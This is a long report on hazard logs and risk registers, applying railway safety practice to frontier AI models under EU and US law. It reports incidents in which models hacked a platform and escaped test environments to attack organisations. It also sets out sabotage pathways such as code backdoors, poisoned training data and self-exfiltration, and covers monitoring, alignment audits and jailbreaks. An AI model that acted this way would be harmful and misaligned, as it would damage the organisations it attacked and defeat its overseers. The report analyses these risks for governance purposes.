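# Hazard Logs and Risk Registers for General-Purpose and Frontier AI Models

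## What is a hazard log, and what does it take for granted?

A hazard log is the record in which safety engineers track each hazard of a system, from the day someone identifies it until someone decides, on evidence, that it needs no further action. Companies that build trains, signalling or military equipment routinely keep one. A risk register is a broader management record, usually for a whole organisation. Lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere now expect developers of the most capable AI models to keep records of this general kind, though developers' internal registers are largely unpublished. Hazard logs are older than these models, and engineers developed them for machines with a known purpose.

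A hazard is a condition or property of a system that can lead to harm, meaning injury or damage. A wet floor is a hazard and a hip broken by slipping on it is a harm, though most people cross wet floors without falling. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a wet floor in a locked cellar carries less risk than one in a hospital corridor.

The management and safety meanings of "risk" get mixed up in writing about AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and hazard logs use this sense. ISO 31073, the vocabulary that accompanies ISO 31000, defines a hazard as a source of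 potential harm.

The two senses also explain how the two records differ. A train's hazard log covers the ways that one train can hurt people. The train operator's risk register might list a door accident next to a strike and a lost contract, because all three threaten the company's aims. An AI developer's register can go further and include harm to people who never dealt with the company, such as what EU law calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. In practice, the distinction between log and register is less clear. ASEMS's *Hazard Log* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, notes that some people find the name misleading, since a hazard log also holds accidents, controls and the reasoning behind each decision.

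### One entry from start to finish

One hazard on a passenger train is an outside door that is unlocked and free to open while the train moves. On 10 June 2006, a first-class door slid open on a London to Sheffield train travelling at 79 mph. The brake came on automatically, but the driver could not tell from his cab lights what had happened, and he overrode it. The train ran for about five minutes with the door open, and cameras showed an adult with children walking past the gap. Nobody was hurt. *Passenger door open on a moving train near Desborough* (2007), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the door system in enough detail to sketch the log entry an engineer might have kept for this hazard. The sketch does not come from the train's own log. Its fields mostly follow Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook*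 (2022), a guide for railway projects.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Outside door unlocked and free to open while the train moves |
| Possible accident | Passenger falls from the train |
| Causes | Lock switch jams in the "locked" position; door controller sends a false opening command; someone pulls the emergency door handle |
| Controls | Spring-loaded latch; relays that block powered opening at speed; circuit that applies the brake if a door comes open |
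| Evidence | Latch tests under worst-case forces; wiring checks; tests of each fault response |
| Control owners | Door supplier, train builder, train operator |
| Status | Closed once every control is in place and has passed its tests |

A hazard log records the hazard, its causes and the accident in separate fields because they rarely match one to one. Any of several faults can unlock a door, and fixing one leaves the others. An unlocked door also may not hurt anybody. Abbott Risk Consulting describes an accident as the end of a sequence in which a hazard leads to harm only if a barrier fails, some other event occurs, or both.

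The next step is to estimate the risk. Abbott Risk Consulting allows three routes: apply a standard that already covers the hazard, compare the system with an accepted one, or estimate severity and likelihood explicitly. Severity is easy to estimate here, since a fall at 79 mph is likely to kill. Likelihood is harder, and engineers usually estimate it from service history and the structure of the design. The type of lock switch on the Sheffield train had been in service for over 30 years, much of it in safety-critical circuits. For the false opening command, RAIB relied on the structure of the design. A software error alone could not have driven the door open, because separate relays had to confirm that the train was moving slowly and that the crew had released the doors. Both would have had to fail together. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, and RAIB judged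 the result small enough to ignore.

The same example shows the difference between inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, and residual risk, the risk that remains after them. Without the relays, one software error could open a door at speed, whereas with them a relay would also have to fail at the same moment.

Each control then needs evidence that it works. The latch on this door could drop into place only if the motor first pulled the door tight against its frame. Development tests, which included a train standing on tilted track, showed that pulling it tight took a motor current of 3.0 amps. The designers meant to set the limit at 4.7 amps, which left a margin of 1.7 amps. With evidence like this in the entry, an outsider can check the test conditions, the result and the margin.

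The term "risk owner" oversimplifies who is responsible for a hazard. The Ministry of Defence guidance holds that no single person owns the work of reducing a hazard, apart from whoever has overall authority for the system, because different people are responsible for the controls. A contractor may own a design change while the user owns an operating procedure, so the guidance assigns an owner to each control. Abbott Risk Consulting adds that the person named in the log has to know about the action and accept it, which often matters.

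Someone with authority then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, against a criterion the organisation chose beforehand. In British practice, the criterion is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some industries also set numerical thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

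Abbott Risk Consulting lists four usual statuses for a hazard log entry. An entry is open until people agree what to do, resolved when they have agreed on an action but not finished it, and closed when they have finished it. It is cancelled if it turns out not to be a hazard or if another entry fully covers it. Under ASEMS guidance, engineers never delete an entry. They close it with a reason, such as "out of scope", so that people can later see why it was closed.

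UNISIG's *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022) is a public, 279-page log for the European Train Control System, a signalling system. Its revision history for January 2011 shows that hazards 38 and 39 were added with no text yet, and that hazard 16 was closed through change request 842 for a named version of the specification. Anyone can trace hazard 16 to the design change that closed it. Closure is provisional in a sense, since Abbott Risk Consulting tells engineers to update the log after any incident involving the system.

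### Five assumptions, and what general-purpose models do to them

The door entry works because five things are more or less true: the system has a boundary, it has a stated use, engineers know the conditions in which it will run, its design stays the same long enough for test results to remain valid, and some organisation is responsible for it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that a risk register should document the scope and assumptions under which people identified the risks, along with their methods and every later change. This is mostly paperwork for a train, but it is the first difficulty with an AI model.

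A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into many different products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are among the most advanced of its time. General-purpose models do not meet the assumption of a stated use at all. They meet the other four assumptions only imperfectly, and the railway cases suggest that the same is true of trains.

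**System boundary.** Engineers define the system and its boundary before they start a hazard log. For the door, the system includes the lock, controller and wiring but not the platform or the passengers. A company that buys access to an AI model can train it further on its own data, connect it to search engines or payment systems, and sell the result under its own name. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list such dependencies or to say who is responsible for each connection. It is therefore unclear whether a log entry describes the model, the product around it, or both.

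**Stated use.** ASEMS guidance requires the log to record the system's scope of use. For the Sheffield train, that was passenger service on a known route at up to 125 mph. This keeps the list of hazards finite, because engineers can leave out anything the train will never do. A general-purpose model has no comparable statement. Ziosi and colleagues argue that its developers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, yet most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Without a stated use, it is unclear when the list is long enough.

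**Known operating conditions.** Railways also meet unexpected conditions. In September 2018 some doors on a London Underground train opened without a command, probably because faults elsewhere had overloaded the control system. The operator, who had never faced this situation before, bypassed the circuit that stops a train from leaving with its doors open. The train then ran for 56 seconds, at up to 62 km/h, with ten doorways open, according to RAIB's *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019). RAIL's *Isolated safety systems let train move with doors open* (2024) reports that in May 2023 a train at Styal, near Manchester, started with several doors open because its safety systems had been isolated in an attempt to correct a fault. In both cases the control would have worked if people had left it switched on.

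Still, the conditions a train runs in vary within limits that engineers can mostly write down. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how a user words the request, which tools the model can reach and what other software surrounds it. Developers therefore have to say how far a test result applies to conditions that nobody has tried.

**Stable design.** The Desborough door shows how quickly a design change can make good evidence out of date. In spring 2006 the fleet's door controllers received a software upgrade to cure a fault in some indicator lamps. By mistake, the upgrade also capped the motor current in certain conditions at 0.9 amps, less than a third of what the latch needed. Before release, the supplier, Faiveley, tested only whether the intended change worked. Its engineers assumed that too little current would make doors fail to lock in ordinary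 use, but the cap applied in the rare sequence that follows a lock fault. About eight weeks after the last train received the upgrade, a plastic particle 2.5 mm long jammed a lock switch at Luton station, and the latch probably could not engage.

RAIB named the way the controller handled the lock fault as the cause and the upgrade as a contributory factor. An engineer who read the log that spring would still have found a valid test and a comfortable margin for a control that no longer worked as tested.

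AI developers have one advantage here, since they can freeze a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and name each version. But other companies adapt the model, and developers change the safeguards and tools around it between versions, so it is an open question which results carry over from one version to the next and which have to be established again.

**One accountable organisation.** This assumption was already a simplification for trains. HSBC Rail owned the Sheffield train, Midland Mainline ran it, Bombardier built it, Faiveley made the doors and Schaltbau was responsible for the lock switch. This division left gaps in responsibility. Faiveley's instructions told staff to lock a faulty door out of service. But the operator and the train builder had agreed in review meetings how prominently the train's computer should display each fault, and this one was in a class that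 nobody on board had to look at, so the staff never knew about it. Faiveley had assumed that they would lock the door, so it included no test that would have shown that the motor also failed to hold the door shut once the train moved off.

Railway engineers deal with gaps of this kind by recording each assumption of use, meaning a condition about how others will use a component that its safety argument depends on. Abbott Risk Consulting calls these application conditions and says that each should stay open until the recipient has confirmed that they understand it and accept responsibility. Sharma, writing on hazard logs in complex rail projects, describes a structured way to link several logs and transfer hazards between organisations. So the method can work across many organisations, provided that each condition reaches a known recipient who agrees to it. The developer of a general-purpose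 model may have thousands of business customers, and when it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot know who the recipients are, so there may be nobody to accept the conditions it records. Ziosi and colleagues add that the roles themselves overlap, with companies such as Microsoft and Google acting as both producers and providers of AI.

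## What does the law require model providers to record?

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It contains two duties that people often confuse because both are about identifying and reducing risk. Article 9 covers AI systems that have an intended purpose and that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which have no stated use, regardless of what anyone builds on them. Article 9 is much closer to a hazard log, but it does not apply yet. Article 55 already applies, and most of the detail about what to record under it comes from a voluntary code.

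### Article 9: systems with a purpose

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must set up, document and maintain a risk management process for the system's whole life. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to start with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider estimates those risks, adds those that could come from foreseeable misuse, and revisits the list with data collected after the system is on the market. It then adopts measures until it judges both the overall residual risk and the residual risk "associated with each hazard" to be acceptable.

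That last phrase comes close to describing a hazard log, since it requires a judgement on each hazard. As with a train, the intended purpose limits the risks the provider has to look for. The provider must also test the system against thresholds set in advance to suit that purpose. Article 9 excludes any risk that the provider could not reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

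EU lawmakers postponed these rules in July 2026. Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. The recitals to the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as the reasons. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some high-risk systems may therefore never have an Article 9 record.

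### Article 55: models without one

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. As the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces it, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has to:

- evaluate the model, which includes documented attempts to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
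- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Under the article, the risks can come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The text does not use the word "hazard" or refer to an intended purpose.

The Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), instead of the model's purpose, limits what a provider must consider. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and people who use the model.

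On a plain reading, this leaves out much of what a safety engineer would log. For example, a model might give one patient the wrong dose of a medicine. The harm is serious, but older and weaker models could make the same mistake, so the risk is probably not specific to advanced capabilities. A register that a company kept only to satisfy Article 55 would contain a few very large risks.

The number of companies concerned is also small, at least for now. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of computation), a threshold that is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the EU's code for these models said they had assumed the duties would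 apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

One company can have to keep both kinds of record. A developer that sells a recruitment tool built on its own advanced model already has to meet Article 55 for the model, and will need an Article 9 process for the tool from December 2027. Since the July amendments, the AI Office has been responsible for supervising both, with some exceptions, such as products covered by EU safety law.

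### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 does not specify how to document a risk assessment. Until a European standard exists, providers may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The relevant text is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which the Commission published in 2025. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

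A company that signs the Code writes two main documents. In the Safety and Security Framework, it sets out how it manages systemic risk across all its models. In the Model Report, it explains to the AI Office why a particular model's risks are acceptable. For example, suppose a signatory is training a model that it expects to be unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

**Continuous assessment.** Under Measure 1.2, the company runs light tests on the model throughout its life, at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies in the Framework. For example, it could run automated tests each time the computation used for training doubles, or before more staff get access to the model. It also monitors the model after release and takes account of serious incidents. If any of this looks worrying, the company assesses the model more thoroughly.

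The company completes at least one full assessment before release. It identifies the systemic risks, which always include large-scale cyberattacks because the Code names them, and develops scenarios for how each could happen. It then analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from identification. It does not have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

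**Risk estimate.** Under Measure 3.4, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can give a percentage range for the probability of a given range of damage in euros, or just write "moderate", provided its estimation method is at least state of the art. This flexibility is understandable because there is little data on harm from advanced models. But the AI Office cannot easily compare one company's "moderate" with another's, or check later whether the estimate was right.

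**Acceptance.** The company also sets its own acceptance criteria. Under Measure 4.1, it normally defines systemic risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. A cyber tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Aviation and nuclear thresholds limit the probability of a failure or a death, whereas a capability tier only describes the model. The company has to explain in its justification how the capability relates to the probability of harm, so the justification deserves more scrutiny than the tier.

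The company then adds a safety margin. When setting it, the company has to consider that the model might improve after the tests, that the testers may not have brought out its full abilities, and that someone may get around the safeguards. The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk and gives no figure or unit for it, whereas engineers could state the Desborough door's margin in amps.

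Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict, withdraw, recall or hold back the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again. The commitment covers further development, the company's own use of the model and release to customers.

### What goes into a Model Report

Providers report most of this work to the AI Office in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model, the versions on the market, the principles the model should follow, and how people have used it and are likely to use it. Expected use is the Code's closest equivalent to the railway's scope of use, but it is a forecast, and customers remain free to use the model in ways the provider did not foresee.

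Measure 7.2 may contain the most useful requirement for anyone keeping a register. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the cyber model, one condition might be that a customer connects it to a tool the testers never tried. The company must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

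Measure 7.3 covers the supporting evidence. Samwald and colleagues require all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, a description of how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company also compares the risk with safeguards in place (roughly, residual risk) to the risk when testers have fully elicited the model, meaning they have tried to bring out everything it can do (roughly, inherent risk). It also states the limits of its safeguards and its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into products.

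Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no outside evaluator took part. Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the wider risks, such as a training technique that creates new ways to improve models, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, but it must immediately send an interim report with its justification and the information on wider risks.

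### When the report has to change

The company has to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. Measure 7.6 gives several examples:

- one of the conditions listed in advance has come true
- the model's abilities have changed through further training, new tools or more computing power
- people use the model differently or have built it into new systems
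- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new findings suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate

Most updates are due within "a reasonable amount of time", but when the company deliberately changes a model, it must complete a full assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version.

This stricter rule is meant to prevent mistakes like the one Faiveley made when it upgraded its door software, though it might not have prevented that one. Signatories can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and Faiveley's engineers would presumably have thought the old latch test still was.

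A company must also send an updated report at least every six months on each model that is among its most capable on the market. The company is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed.

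The six-month rule therefore applies only to a developer's newest models. An older model can remain in use for years after its developer has released better ones. Only the event-based triggers then apply, so the company has to notice a change in use or an incident before it updates the report. A train's hazard log, by contrast, is maintained for as long as the train runs.

### A register in pieces

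The Code's commitments and measures do not require a document called a risk register, and its glossary does not define the term. But the measures cover most of the information a register would hold. The table below matches the usual register fields to the relevant measures.

| Register field | Measure | What the company has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 7.1 | Description of the model, its versions and its expected use |
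| Hazard or risk | 2.1 | List of identified systemic risks |
| Causes and possible harm | 2.2, 3.3 | Risk scenarios and a model of how each risk could lead to harm |
| Inherent and residual risk | 3.4, 7.3 | Estimate of probability and severity; comparison with and without safeguards |
| Acceptance criterion | 4.1 | Tiers or other criteria, with a safety margin |
| Controls | 5.1, 6.2, 7.3 | Safety and security measures; limits of the safety measures |
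| Evidence | 3.2, 7.3, 7.4 | Test results, samples and outside reports |
| Assumptions | 7.2, 7.3 | Conditions that would undermine the justification; assumptions about use |
| Owner | 8.1 | Responsibilities by level of the organisation |
| Status | 4.1, 4.2 | Decision on whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable |
| History | 7.6 | Changelog with version number, date and reasons |

The Code's requirements are weakest in the owner and status rows. A company has to say who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the organisation, but does not have to name an owner for each scenario or safeguard. It has to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the Code has no equivalent of the railway's four statuses.

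The links between rows matter more. Measure 7.3 calls for a description of all safety measures and how they meet the Code's general standard of being appropriate and robust, but not for a list of which safeguard addresses which scenario or which test shows that the safeguard works. An inspector can use the European Train Control System's log to trace a risk to the specific change that dealt with it, but might not be able to do so with a Model Report that met every item in the table. A company that kept a proper register would have little trouble writing the report, but writing the report would not make it easy to produce a register.

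Under Measure 10.1, the company must keep up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safeguards and, as far as the company knows, how others have built the model into their systems. It has to provide these records only when the AI Office asks for them, and must retain them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

The company also has to keep track of its processes, its key decisions about systemic risk and its reasons for choosing certain methods. Hazard logs exist to preserve such decisions and reasons, but the company does not have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. The ten-year rule comes before this second list in the text, so it is unclear whether the rule covers the items on the list.

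In the Code's recital on serious incidents, Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so they ask companies to track it beforehand. This is the danger of leaving the records scattered, though there is also a reasonable case for doing so. Large developers probably already keep test results, meeting notes and security reviews in different systems, and copying everything into one file could create a second version that goes out of date.

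### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce Article 55 during its first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

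The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

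Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The power over models comes from Article 91 instead, and Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

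The Commission then turned to specific incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

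By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information that a register should contain. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office had asked the companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) were doing.

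The Code's incident rules only partly solve this problem. A signatory must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Measure 9.2 lists nine items for incident reports, including the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, and the signatory must keep the records for at least five years. But almost every item concerns a single incident, the exception being patterns from monitoring that might be connected to it. The AI Office can therefore receive every report on time and still have to ask for a total across incidents.

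There is also a gap before release, because the AI Office receives a Model Report only when a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened during testing. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the Anthropic incidents to a misconfiguration at a testing partner, Irregular, that gave the model real internet access in what should have been a simulation. A hazard log for the test would have recorded "the test environment has no internet connection" as an assumption, with someone responsible for checking it. Signatories also commit to managing risk during development, but the Code does not clearly require an entry like this.

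Whether Article 55 covers such incidents is unsettled. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks that stem from development. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The exclusion ends once a model goes on the market, so the answer may differ for a released model and an unreleased one tested in the same way. ECO reports that the Commission also wants to know which models were involved.

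In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027. Some of them said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

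### California and New York

American state laws focus more on what developers publish. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and respond to incidents. They must review it every year.

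When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The report must state the model's intended uses. This requirement is closer to the railway's scope of use than anything in the EU Code, but the stated uses do not limit the risks the developer has to assess. If the developer redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

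SB 53 also covers the period before release more directly. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the Californian law, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident. In both states the public can read a developer's framework and its summaries, but not the underlying tests and decisions.

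## What do frontier developers record and publish?

No frontier developer appears to have published a hazard log like the one for European train signalling, though developers publish documents with some of the same contents. They publish safety frameworks like those that California now requires, and system cards, or model cards, which describe the tests on a particular model at its release. Anthropic has also published risk reports since February 2026.

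These are published summaries, and the companies' internal records are probably fuller. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls a sabotage report from 10 February the "external-facing version" of one it had prepared, which implies that another version exists. A company may therefore fill in fields internally that its public documents omit.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) comes closest to a public risk register. It assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use, whereas a system card covers one model. It covers safeguards as well as the models' abilities. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

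Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the framework behind the reports, is narrower. Version 3.0 requires a report to cover every publicly deployed model, but an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. Later reports could therefore cover less than the February one without breaking the policy. It is also unclear whether a model that Anthropic is only testing counts as internally deployed, which matters because Claude's attacks on three organisations happened during tests.

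The company-wide scope is useful for older models, which the EU Code's six-month rule does not cover. Anthropic analysed two models for the risk of known chemical and biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model and had the stronger of its two sets of protections, ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4 was older and less capable, but it was the most capable model with only the lighter set, ASL-2. A less capable model with fewer safeguards can be easier to misuse, and a record covering only the newest model would leave out this risk.

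The February report has a chapter on each of four threat models, which Anthropic chose using criteria in an appendix. The table below condenses the report's summary. A classifier here is a separate program that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic changed its ratings in August 2026, so the last column shows the ratings as of February.

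| Threat model | Models | Capabilities | Safeguards | Outlook | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage: a model with wide access tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions | Mainly Opus 4.6 | Heavy internal use; Anthropic believes it has no consistent dangerous goals | Internal monitoring, security controls, alignment audits | Better assessments and safeguards as models get better at subversion | Very low but not negligible |
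| Automated research that speeds up technical fields dangerously | Opus 4.6 | Does long software tasks well; far from fully automating research | Monitoring of research ability; checks for dangerous goals | New tests, because models are outgrowing the current ones | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons, made by individuals or small groups | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | High levels of knowledge; noticeably less in Sonnet 4 | Classifiers, bug bounties, user vetting and protection against theft for Opus 4.6; less for Sonnet 4 | Watch for new jailbreaks; adjust access controls | Very low but not negligible |
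| New chemical or biological weapons, made by better-resourced groups | Opus 4.6 | Not yet able to help such groups | Monitoring of capabilities | Possibly classifiers and other methods | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The table has no probabilities, so its ratings are as hard to compare and check as a rating of "moderate", which the EU Code allows. The row with the highest rating also has the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's case for that rating depends mostly on the model's inability to help, so the rating would need to change if a later model could help.

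### How Anthropic reaches a rating

The chapters contain more than the table. For sabotage, Anthropic first argues that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect Opus 4.6 to have dangerous goals. Its pre-release tests found no consistent dangerous goals. These results would mean little if the model could hide its goals from the testers, so Anthropic also argues that the model could not have undermined the tests. Anthropic adds that the model is weak at long software tasks and at reasoning that people cannot read.

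Anthropic then assesses eight pathways to sabotage, including backdoors in code, poisoned training data for future models and a model that copies itself out of the company's control. These are closer to hazard log entries than the four rows of the summary are. One pathway is sabotage inside other AI developers, and another is sabotage inside major governments. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about how these organisations use its models, so the system boundary is a problem here too.

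Anthropic estimates the severity of sabotage indirectly, by how much sabotage could raise the chance of some other catastrophe. It gives priority to cases where that chance would rise by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. The extra percentage point would add half as much expected harm as the original two, so Anthropic ranks sabotage close to the catastrophes themselves.

The likelihood rating for sabotage depends on how people work with the model. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, and highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight. The rating could therefore go out of date without any new model if staff started to review less. A railway hazard log would list the level of human review as an operating condition.

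### Marginal and industry-wide risk

Each chapter assesses risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Industry-wide, or "absolute," risk is what the world would face if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's.

The marginal risk from one company's model can be very different from the industry-wide risk. Suppose four companies each offer a model that gives an amateur the same help with a known weapon. The marginal risk from any one of them is close to zero, since the amateur could use another model, but the industry-wide risk could still be high. The February summary has only one rating per threat model, with no indication of which kind of risk it measures.

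Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other companies did. It now argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy therefore separates what the company plans to do by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

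This argument has some merit, but it could also excuse a lot. A train operator could not justify an unlocked door by pointing out that other operators' doors open too. Railway engineers may compare a system with another, but only if people already accept the other as safe. Publishing both assessments helps, because the industry-wide one does not improve when competitors get worse.

Anthropic also makes its acceptance decision for the company as a whole. It believes that its development and deployment of AI pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Under the railway method, someone would accept or reject each hazard's residual risk, whereas Anthropic's approach allows benefits from the company's overall position to outweigh any one of the four risks.

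### Goals with dates

Neither the summary table nor the standard chapter outline includes an owner or a status. Anthropic publishes something closer to a status in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed.

One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap, set in February 2026, was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and committed to assess the result in a report comparing the two. It built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties run between 20 April and 11 September. It marked the goal as completed on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October, but kept the original text in the archive.

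This is similar to closing an entry in a hazard log, but the goal concerns a safeguard, and completing it does not show that the weapons risk is acceptable. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals, not hard commitments.

Anthropic also keeps a public history of its policy. The company says it revised the policy three times between April and May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research, version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps choose the board) the power to request outside review of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

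In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on the same page that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval to six months. Outsiders would probably not have known about these lapses otherwise.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

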